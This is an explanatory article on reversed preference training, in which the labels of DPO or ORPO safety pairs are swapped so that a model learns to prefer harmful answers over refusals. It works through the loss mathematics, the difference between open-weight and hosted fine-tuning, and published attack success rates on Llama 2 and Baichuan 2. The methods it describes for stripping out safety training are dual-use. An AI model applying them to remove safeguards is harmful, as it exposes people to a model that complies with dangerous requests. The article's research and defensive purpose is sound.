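# Reversed Preference Pairs and the Removal of Safety Training from Language Models

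## What are preference pairs, and what does it mean to reverse them?

A preference pair is a unit of training data for a language model. It consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. Developers use preference pairs for many purposes, such as adjusting tone, improving accuracy, and teaching chat models to refuse harmful requests. To teach refusal, they mark a refusal as chosen and a harmful answer as rejected. Whoever prepares the data assigns these labels, so a person can reverse the pairs by marking the harmful answer as chosen, and then use the same method to train refusals out of a model.

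### How a chat model learns to refuse

Chat models typically go through three stages of training. *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs* (Yi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of these stages as knowledge, the ability to follow instructions, and values, respectively.

A language model gets its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes more computing power than any other. The resulting model continues text. It has learned from whatever its training text contained, including dangerous material, and nothing in the training objective favours declining a request.

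In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers token by token. Training lowers $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$, which makes the answers in the data more probable. The data contains one target answer per prompt and no examples of bad answers.

Preference training adds that information. Its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's comparisons of answers to train a separate reward model, which then scores the chat model's output during further training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. *Preference tuning*, a documentation page from Together AI, a company that sells model training, explains that a model learns from a single target in supervised fine-tuning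 and from the difference between a good answer and a bad one in preference tuning.

Why compare answers at all, when a rater could just score each one? For safety in particular, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the reasons: there is no ground truth to score against, people's judgements of a violation are subjective, and the same score can mean different things in different contexts. A rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves a six or a seven can often still say which of two answers is better. DPO connects such comparisons to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ has a hidden score $R(y)$ and that the probability of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

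$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(R(y) - R(y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference counts, so the formula works without anybody ever writing down a score.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks, usually in a sentence or two. Safety training makes refusals probable for certain prompts, but a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the ability to comply. Yi and colleagues start from the premise that the harmful knowledge stays in the model after safety training and that further training can bring it back out.

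### The safety pair and its reversal

OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the documentation for its hosted DPO service, gives a harmless example in which a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer describes the clouds and gives the day's high and low. The non-preferred answer says only that it is not particularly cold. Training on many such pairs makes the model more informative. If the two labels were swapped in every pair, the same training job would make the model curt, even though the text of the data had not changed.

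In a safety preference pair, the prompt is a harmful request, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer is harmful. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a triplet of a question $q$, an unsafe response $r_u$ and a safe response $r_s$. It writes the attacker's objective as $\mathcal{L}(\theta; q, r_u, r_s)$ and the defender's as $\mathcal{L}(\theta; q, r_s, r_u)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. Both objectives use the same function, with the last two arguments swapped.

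Researchers produce pairs that favour the harmful answer in two ways. The first is to swap the labels of an existing safety pair, which gives a *reversed pair*. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) defines this operation formally. The dataset contains $N$ triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, each made up of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. An attacker picks a set $A$ of at most $K$ triples and turns each into $(x, y_l, y_w)$. Reversal is complete when $A$ covers the whole dataset.

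A *harmful-preferred pair* is newly made to remove safety training. Yi and colleagues gave harmful requests to the safety-trained model, used its refusals as the rejected answers, and took harmful answers from another source as the chosen ones. The rejected answers are therefore text that this model actually produces. A refusal from an old safety dataset may use wording that the model would rarely choose, so the two kinds of pair may not have the same effect, even though both label the harmful answer as preferred.

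| Kind of pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety preference pair | Refusal | Harmful answer | Safety data |
| Reversed pair | Harmful answer | Refusal | The same safety data with labels swapped |
| Harmful-preferred pair | Harmful answer | The model's own refusal | Newly made |

Reversed preference training covers training on either of the last two. The literature has no settled term for it. Yi and colleagues use "reverse alignment", and the 2026 paper on robust DPO uses "label flips". Zhang and colleagues use "misalignment", and call safety training applied afterwards to repair the model "realignment". "Misalignment" is awkward because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it more broadly, for a system's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. A model can comply with harmful requests after reversed training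 without having such a propensity of its own.

### Open weights and hosted training

To retrain a model, a person needs either the model itself or a company willing to do the training. The defender's options are very different in the two cases.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that people who hold the weights can train the model on any data with any method, without anyone else seeing. They can also easily switch off the filters that the developer ships with the model to catch harmful prompts or answers. The developer cannot take the model back. The paper contrasts this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively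 and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers have to set the margin of safety differently for open-weight models, because they lose most of their deployment-side protections once they release the weights.

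In the hosted setting, the provider keeps the weights. A customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains a private copy of its model on it, and the customer gets access to the result through an interface. According to the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the customer controls only the data, while the provider can see, filter or alter that data and picks the training algorithm and its settings. Some customers upload harmful examples without knowing it, because they cannot or do not inspect what they have collected. Huang and colleagues write that providers usually don't repeat the safety training after each customer's job because it costs too much to do for every request and can spoil the customization the customer paid for.

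Providers can also test the finished model. OpenAI assesses each one across 13 safety categories and blocks its deployment if too many test cases in any category fail. Open-weight developers cannot impose this check on other people's copies of their models.

Companies that release open models and companies that host fine-tuning also have different incentives. In *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, an autumn 2023 commentary in Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that a company's liability for an open model should end when somebody else fine-tunes it, but that a company remains liable when it trains and serves the customer's version. He considered harmful fine-tuning a bigger problem for OpenAI than for Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models.

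OpenAI has since begun to phase out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Together AI still offers hosted DPO, as does AWS for Amazon's Nova models.

### Two terms from the experiments

Most of the studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that takes less computing power than retraining the whole model. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix $W$ it is applied to and trains a small correction, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 10, LoRA trains 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Yi and colleagues also chose LoRA because retraining every weight risks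 wiping out abilities the model already has, and an attacker wants a model that is both compliant and competent. The correction is also a small file that people can share separately from the model. Lambert predicted in 2023 that removing a popular model's safety training might one day be as simple as merging such a file.

The attack success rate is the usual measure of the outcome. The experimenter sends $N$ harmful test requests to the model, and a judge, nearly always another language model, decides for each reply whether it is a harmful answer:

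$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of replies judged harmful}}{N}.$$

The term comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024), for instance, computes a rate for each type of adversarial prompt and takes a weighted average. In studies of fine-tuning, the attack happens before the test, and the test requests can be plain.

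Rates from different papers are hard to compare because the judges and test requests differ. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade replies to 330 requests from 1 to 5, and their "harmfulness rate" counts only the fives. Zhang and colleagues used 1,900 questions and a majority vote among three judge models, which had an agreement of 0.84 with human annotators on a sample. The choice of requests can matter even more than the judge. Yi and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with its safety training intact had a success rate below 1% on one set of requests and about 44% on another. A rate of 45% after an attack would therefore be a large increase on the first set and almost no change on the second, so the figure is of little use without the same model's rate before the attack.

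### From imitation to reversed preferences, 2023–2024

Two papers published a day apart in October 2023 found that a little further training can undo safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight Llama 2 chat model on their own machines and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service. A hundred or fewer harmful examples removed most of the safety behaviour of both models, although developers had used thousands or even millions of data points to train it. The models also complied with kinds of harmful request that were not in the examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened safety too, but less. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, got a similar result on eight open models from five organisations, and reported that these still responded properly to everyday questions.

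Lambert took the two papers as evidence that safety training in downloadable weights protects the developer from blame but does little against malicious users. He still favoured releasing the weights. Qi and colleagues instead used the same data to call for stronger safety protocols around custom fine-tuning.

Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate harmful answers, and the attack data contained no refusals. In 2024 researchers turned to preference training itself. *Best-of-Venom*, from April, considered an attacker who slips some of their own preference pairs into an otherwise clean dataset. At a conference that August, Yi and colleagues presented an attack that ran DPO on pairs that marked the harmful answer as preferred. They reasoned that if preference training can install a preference for refusing, it can also install the opposite one. They also tested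 several versions of the supervised attack, and shared their code with other researchers only on request. Huang and colleagues' survey lists another paper on the subject, *Defending against Reverse Preference Attacks is Difficult*.

The first results varied more between models than that title might suggest. In tests by Yi and colleagues, reversed DPO was about as effective as imitation at breaking the refusals of Baichuan2-Chat, a Chinese open-weight model, but had little or no effect on those of Llama 2.

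## What does a swapped pair change in the training objective?

DPO training lowers a loss that depends on the model's probabilities for the two answers in a pair. Swapping the labels changes only which answer the formula treats as chosen. The effect on the first training step is easy to state, and the end point can be calculated exactly for a model with only two possible answers. A real model is harder to predict, mostly because it can give answers outside the pair.

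### The DPO loss

Take a pair with prompt $x$, chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was when training began. The loss for this pair is

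$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithms are natural, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the trainer sets. Training on a dataset lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

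Each term in the brackets is a log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable the chosen answer is than the rejected one. The margin $m$ is therefore $\beta$ times the increase in that log-odds since training began. If training doubles the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, $m$ increases by $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$.

Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the objective of RLHF, which maximises a reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. Under the best model for that objective, each answer's probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ shows that a model's probabilities imply a reward for each answer, equal to $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every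 answer. The constant cancels when one answer's implied reward is subtracted from the other's, so the difference is $m$, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives $\sigma(m)$ as the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it measures how badly the model predicts the label in the data.

Before the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so for every pair $m = 0$, the predicted probability is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. No term in the formula depends on whether an answer is a refusal or a harmful response.

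### The gradient of a swapped pair

To see what training does with the loss, differentiate it with respect to the margin:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{dm} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = -\sigma(-m).$$

The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, in the form Rafailov and colleagues use:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

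Each step of gradient descent raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the update. It is 0.5 at $m=0$, about 0.12 at $m=2$ and about 0.02 at $m=4$, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less influence as $m$ grows. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

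Swapping the labels changes the loss to $-\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is still the margin of the originally chosen answer. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $+\sigma(m)$. At the start of training, where $m=0$, the derivative is $-\tfrac12$ for the original pair and $+\tfrac12$ for the swapped pair. The rest of the gradient is the same for both, so the two gradients are exact opposites. One step of plain gradient descent on the swapped pair therefore moves the model the same distance as a step on the original pair, in the opposite direction.

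Away from $m=0$ the symmetry goes. The two losses differ by exactly $m$, since

$$-\log\sigma(-m) = -\log\sigma(m) + m,$$

so at $m=2$, for example, the original pair has a derivative of $-0.12$ and the swapped pair one of $+0.88$. A swapped pair pushes back about seven times as hard on a model that has already moved that far.

This comparison assumes that both pairs use the same reference model. When someone applies reversed preference training to a safety-trained chat model, the reference is normally a frozen copy of that model. The margin therefore starts at zero again, and each reversed pair has an initial weight of one half, however strongly the earlier training favoured refusal.

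Suppose instead that two copies of one model are trained in parallel, one with the original labels and one with swapped labels. After the first step, the copies have different parameters. The gradient depends on the current parameters, and a network's log-probabilities are not linear in its parameters, so the second steps are no longer equal and opposite. Probabilities also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much a high refusal rate can rise. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, a ninefold increase in the odds of refusal raises the rate to 99.9%, while a ninefold decrease lowers it to about 92%. These changes are the same size in log-odds, but a tester would notice only the decrease.

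The model's starting point also affects which answer the gradient changes most. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) maps the loss's gradient against the probabilities of the two answers. Where the chosen answer is improbable and the rejected one probable, the gradient mostly raises the chosen answer and hardly changes the rejected one. Where the rejected answer is already very improbable, the gradient mostly lowers it further. A refusing model trained on a reversed pair begins in the first region, because the refusal it is likely to give is now the rejected answer. With the original safety pair, it begins in the second. Feng and colleagues derived this from the formula and left experiments for later, so it describes a tendency of the loss and doesn't predict what a particular model will do.

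### Where training settles

So far each pair has had one label. Suppose now that the same prompt and the same two answers, $A$ and $B$, appear many times, and that a share $p$ of the labels prefers $A$. Let $m$ be the margin of $A$ over $B$. The average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_p(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

and its derivative simplifies to

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_p}{dm} = -p\,\sigma(-m) + (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - p.$$

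The loss stops falling when $\sigma(m) = p$, that is, when the model's predicted preference matches the share of labels in the data. Solving for the margin gives $m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing by $\beta$ turns the margin back into log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

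Training multiplies the reference model's odds by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. If the labels split evenly, the odds stay the same. Swapping every label replaces $p$ with $1-p$, which shifts the log-odds by the same amount in the opposite direction. A partly reversed dataset has more complicated effects on a real model.

With two answers, the formula needs only the share of labels favoring each one. With more answers, it still holds if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, but real preferences need not fit that model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum still exists and is unique in a more general setting, though there is usually no formula for it, only a condition it must satisfy.

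### A model that complies once in a hundred times

A hypothetical model can respond to a harmful request only with a fixed refusal or a fixed harmful answer. It complies 1% of the time, so its odds of complying are 1 to 99. If it is trained with DPO until the loss stops falling, and compliance is the preferred response in a fraction $p = 0.9$ of the labels, those odds are multiplied by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta} = 9^{1/\beta}$.

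With $\beta=1$, the new odds of compliance are 9 to 99, a rate of about 8%. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is 81, so the odds are 81 to 99 and the rate is 45%. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, and compliance is almost certain. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a model that initially complied 10% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Compliance, from 1% | Compliance, from 10% |
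|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 9 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 81 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 22 | about 3.5 billion | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Every row uses the same labels, but because $\beta$ is in an exponent, moderate changes in it greatly change the final refusal rate. The result also depends on the starting refusal rate. With $\beta=1$, the same labels shift both models' log-odds by the same amount, but leave one refusing eleven times out of twelve and the other half the time. Two chat models with different refusal rates could therefore show quite different attack success rates after the same reversed training, even if it moved both equally far.

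The bottom row implies about one refusal in 35 million replies, but a training run of ordinary length would stop long before reaching that rate. The formula gives the point where training would eventually settle, and a real run may end anywhere before it.

What happens if the 1% rate was itself the product of DPO? Suppose that before safety training the model complied one time in twelve, with odds of 1 to 11. The developer ran DPO with $\beta=1$ and 90% of labels in favour of refusal, which divided the odds by nine and gave 1 to 99. Reversed training with 90% of labels in favour of compliance then multiplies them by nine and gives 1 to 11 again. In general, if $o$ is the odds of compliance before safety training,

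$$o \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{-1/\beta} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} = o.$$

Training on reversed pairs with the same $p$ and $\beta$ returns the model to the odds of complying it had before safety training, and no further. That could still be a large change if the model had complied readily before that training.

The cancellation is exact only if both rounds run to their optimum and the second round uses the safety-trained model as its reference. Developers also combine DPO with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so there is often no single $p$ and $\beta$ to match. The example is still a useful baseline, in which reversed labels cancel the shift that earlier labels produced without making the model more harmful than it was before that shift.

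### When every label agrees

In the example, one label in ten still preferred the refusal, and those labels stop the margin from growing indefinitely. A fully reversed dataset has no such labels. Even a dataset with some disagreement usually contains each prompt only once or twice, so the labels for any particular pair are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this unanimity can also arise by chance. If 80% of people would prefer one answer, a sample of a few people may all prefer it.

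With $p=1$ the derivative of the loss is $\sigma(m)-1$, which is negative for every finite $m$, so the loss keeps falling toward zero as the margin grows and has no finite optimum. In the two-answer formula, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is infinite and stays infinite when divided by $\beta$, so the ideal solution gives the rejected answer a probability of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the restraint that is supposed to keep a DPO-trained model near its reference weakens as preferences become more certain.

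Where a run ends then depends on how long it goes on. A rough calculation shows the pattern. Suppose that gradient descent could adjust the log-odds of the two answers directly, as a single number. Its growth per unit of training time $t$ would be $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, and the margin would satisfy

$$m + e^m = 1 + \beta^2 t.$$

Reaching a margin of 4 would take almost seven times as long as reaching a margin of 2. The margin never stops growing, but its growth is roughly logarithmic in training time. A real network adjusts billions of parameters shared by all its prompts, so the equation describes how growth slows but doesn't predict its actual speed.

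With unanimous labels, $\beta$ no longer sets an end point, but it still affects how fast the model moves. In this simplified calculation, a lower $\beta$ slows the early growth in log-odds because the gradient carries a factor of $\beta$, which can run against the intuition from the table. Comparing two reversed training runs therefore requires knowing their length as well as their $\beta$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention stopping early as one way to limit the drift. They also suggest that older RLHF may drift less because its separate reward model never fits unanimous labels perfectly, which would take infinite scores. The imperfect fit limits how far the chat model moves. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which has a finite target. In the two-answer case with unanimous labels and equally frequent answers,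 IPO settles at a log-odds shift of $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ has the role of $\beta$. Reversing all the labels changes the shift at which training settles to $-1/(2\tau)$.

### Lowering the refusal without raising the harmful answer

Making a refusal less probable does not necessarily make the harmful answer more probable, as it would if those were the only two possible answers, because a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of texts. The margin depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in the pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO control this ratio without controlling how far either answer's own probability moves from the reference.

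The example now has a third category for all other responses. Before reversed training, the model gives a particular refusal 98% of the time, a particular harmful answer 1% of the time, and something else 1% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, we assume training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer over the refusal by nine. Here are two of the many ways to do that.

| | This refusal | This harmful answer | Anything else |
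|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| The harmful answer gains | 90.7% | 8.3% | 1% |
| The refusal loses | 10.9% | 1% | 88.1% |

In both cases the margin is $\log 9$ and the loss is about 0.11, so DPO does not favor one over the other. In the last row the model has nearly stopped giving its old refusal, yet it is no more likely than before to give the harmful answer in the data. The 88% could consist of refusals in other words, evasions, broken text, or harmful answers that are not in the dataset. A tester who searches replies for the old refusal would therefore see a collapse in safety, even though a count of usable harmful answers might show little change.

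Feng and colleagues write the loss in terms of two ratios, $x_1$ for the chosen answer and $x_2$ for the rejected one, each being the answer's current probability divided by its reference probability. They find that the loss's sensitivity to $x_1$, divided by its sensitivity to $x_2$, equals $x_2/x_1$. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss is at first equally sensitive to each. Once the margin is positive, $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$ and the loss is more sensitive to $x_2$. When the odds have grown ninefold, it is nine times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$. *3D-Properties* (2024) examines the limit of this imbalance, where the gradient on the rejected answer becomes extremely large and the gradient on the chosen answer very small.

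That argument depends on the units, though. It measures sensitivity to an answer's probability, and the loss is by construction very sensitive to changes in a small probability. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats an answer as a single token and looks at logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. There the gradient raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one with the same weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. *3D-Properties* likewise finds that the gradients from the two answers have a similar scale at the level of single tokens. So the algebra proves that suppressing the rejected answer is enough to bring the loss down, but not that a network will always do this instead of promoting the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the loss for a reference model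 that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest wherever the rejected answer's probability is near zero, almost regardless of the chosen answer's.

Experiments with ordinary preference data show that training can lower the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. When Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters using DPO, both probabilities fell, the rejected answer's faster, so probability must have moved to texts that were in neither column of the data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the chosen answer's probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout.

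In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and examine where the probability goes, using one prompt and single-token answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most, so training on a preference between two negative answers made the opposite answer more likely.

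Razin and colleagues also used DPO with correctly labeled pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the drop to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. When the answers share most of their features, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the preferred one. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss function.

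These results concern correctly labelled data, so they apply to reversed pairs only by analogy. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request usually share little wording, which should make displacement milder than it is between two refusals, but the loss allows displacement in either direction. A falling DPO loss on reversed pairs shows that the model has learned to tell the two answers apart in the labelled order, but not that it will write fluent harmful text.

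### ORPO and its imitation term

ORPO closes off the option of lowering only the rejected answer. Hong, Lee and Thorne designed it so that developers could do supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage, without a reference model. The loss, as Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, define it and *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it out in one line, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

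Here $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score worse merely for being long. The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer. The second is the preference term, which compares the two answers and is weighted by $\lambda$.

ORPO has one term that holds up the probability of the chosen answer and another that pushes down the probability of the rejected one. DPO lacks the first term, and supervised fine-tuning lacks the second. Hong and colleagues demonstrated the gap in supervised fine-tuning by training a small model, OPT-350M, only on the chosen answers from a dialogue dataset. The probability of the rejected answers rose as well.

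Swapping the labels changes both terms of the ORPO loss, so the model is trained to imitate the harmful answer and to prefer it to the refusal. ORPO on reversed pairs therefore contains a complete supervised attack of the kind that Qi and colleagues ran in 2023, plus a penalty on the refusal. In the three-category table, if each answer stands for a single token, the imitation term is about 2.1 lower when the harmful answer has gained probability than when only the refusal has lost it. The DPO loss is the same in both cases.

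The exact symmetry at the first step also disappears. DPO starts every pair at a margin of zero because it measures change from the reference model. ORPO has no reference and compares the two answers as they stand. The weight on its preference gradient is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + \text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a safety-trained model gives the tokens of its refusal an average probability of 0.9 and those of a harmful answer 0.5, so the odds are 9 and 1. The weight $\delta$ is then 0.1 on the correctly labelled pair, where the model already has the order right, and 0.9 on the reversed pair. The more strongly the model favours its refusal, the harder the preference term pushes against it at the start of training, whereas the starting weight in DPO is one half for every model.

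As the model comes to favour the harmful answer during training, $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, but the imitation term keeps its full weight. Cho and colleagues studied the same arrangement in DPO with an added imitation loss. The chosen answer's probability went towards 100% and the rejected one's towards zero, and the model ended up far from its reference. They regard this as a fault, because a developer who adjusts a working model wants to keep most of it as it was. With reversed pairs, ORPO keeps pulling the model towards the specific harmful texts in the data, and no term in the loss ties it to its earlier behaviour. Only experiments can show how far the two methods differ in attack success rate.

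## How well does reversed preference training remove refusals, compared with other fine-tuning?

Reversed preference training can remove a model's refusals, but how well it works depends on the objective and the model. In published tests, reversed DPO removed most refusals from one family of chat models, left another almost unchanged, and damaged some models so badly that they could hardly hold a conversation. ORPO, whose loss also trains the model to imitate the harmful answer, worked on all four models in the one broad comparison that includes it. On three of them, plain supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers worked about as well.

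### Reversed DPO on Llama 2 and Baichuan 2

Yi and colleagues (2024) attacked four open-weight chat models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2-Chat and Baichuan2-Chat. The developers of both families had used RLHF to teach them to refuse harmful requests. Yi and colleagues tested reversed DPO and three kinds of supervised fine-tuning: on complete harmful answers, on harmful questions followed only by the opening words of a compliant reply, and on ordinary helpful conversations with no harmful content.

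The supervised run on complete answers is the natural comparison for reversed DPO. Both took their harmful answers from the same collection, so the harmful text would not explain a difference in their results. The DPO run also used the model's own refusals as the rejected answers.

The experimenters then sent each model nearly 2,900 requests from four test sets and had GPT-3.5 judge the replies. The table shows the attack success rate on one of those sets, AdvBench, which contains 520 plainly harmful requests. The last two columns give each model's score on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary multi-turn conversations graded out of ten.

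| Model | Untouched | After supervised training on harmful answers | After reversed DPO | Conversation score, untouched | Conversation score, after reversed DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 0.77% | 97.88% | 0.77% | 6.70 | 6.41 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B | 1.92% | 74.42% | 9.42% | 6.97 | 1.77 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | 3.65% | 71.73% | 80.38% | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 13B | 4.04% | 75.77% | 58.85% | 6.68 | 2.96 |

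On the smaller Llama model, four of 520 requests (0.77%) succeeded both before and after reversed DPO, while 509 succeeded after supervised training. Reversed DPO was similarly ineffective on the other three test sets, where the success rate fell by three or four percentage points on two and rose by 0.05 points on the third.

Reversed DPO can also be the stronger attack. On Baichuan2-Chat 7B, it outperformed supervised training on harmful answers in all four test sets, by between two and nine points, although one of the sets overlaps with the training data for both methods. It raised the number of successes on AdvBench from 19 to 418. But the model's conversation score also fell further, to below the 5.51 it had after supervised training.

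The two 13-billion-parameter rows are harder to interpret. Reversed DPO seems to have made the larger Llama model a little more harmful, since its attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 2% to 9%. But its conversation score collapsed, and its attack success rate fell on two other test sets, from 39% to 25% and from 29% to 9%. This fall probably doesn't show an improvement in safety, because the judge counts a reply as a success only if it contains a substantive answer, so a model that can no longer write one will score low without refusing anything. A few sample replies printed by Yi and colleagues fit this reading. The larger Llama model gives a one-sentence answer and then repeats it, and the larger Baichuan model answers a request for a series of posts with only the word "pure". They conclude that on deeply aligned models the method often fails to reverse the refusal or yields invalid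 responses.

The results for the larger Baichuan model are harder to interpret because nearly every kind of fine-tuning damaged it. Supervised training on harmful answers lowered its conversation score to 3.60, and even training on harmless conversations lowered the score to about 3.8. Reversed DPO damaged the model somewhat more than either of these and removed fewer refusals than the supervised attack.

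### Was it the setting of β?

Yi and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two families may come from β. They searched over β and the training step size for each model, and reported the runs that did best on attack success and a test of general knowledge. The β they chose was larger for both Llama models than for either Baichuan model. By the two-answer formula, a larger β should keep a model closer to its reference, here a model that refuses, and Llama2-Chat did move less.

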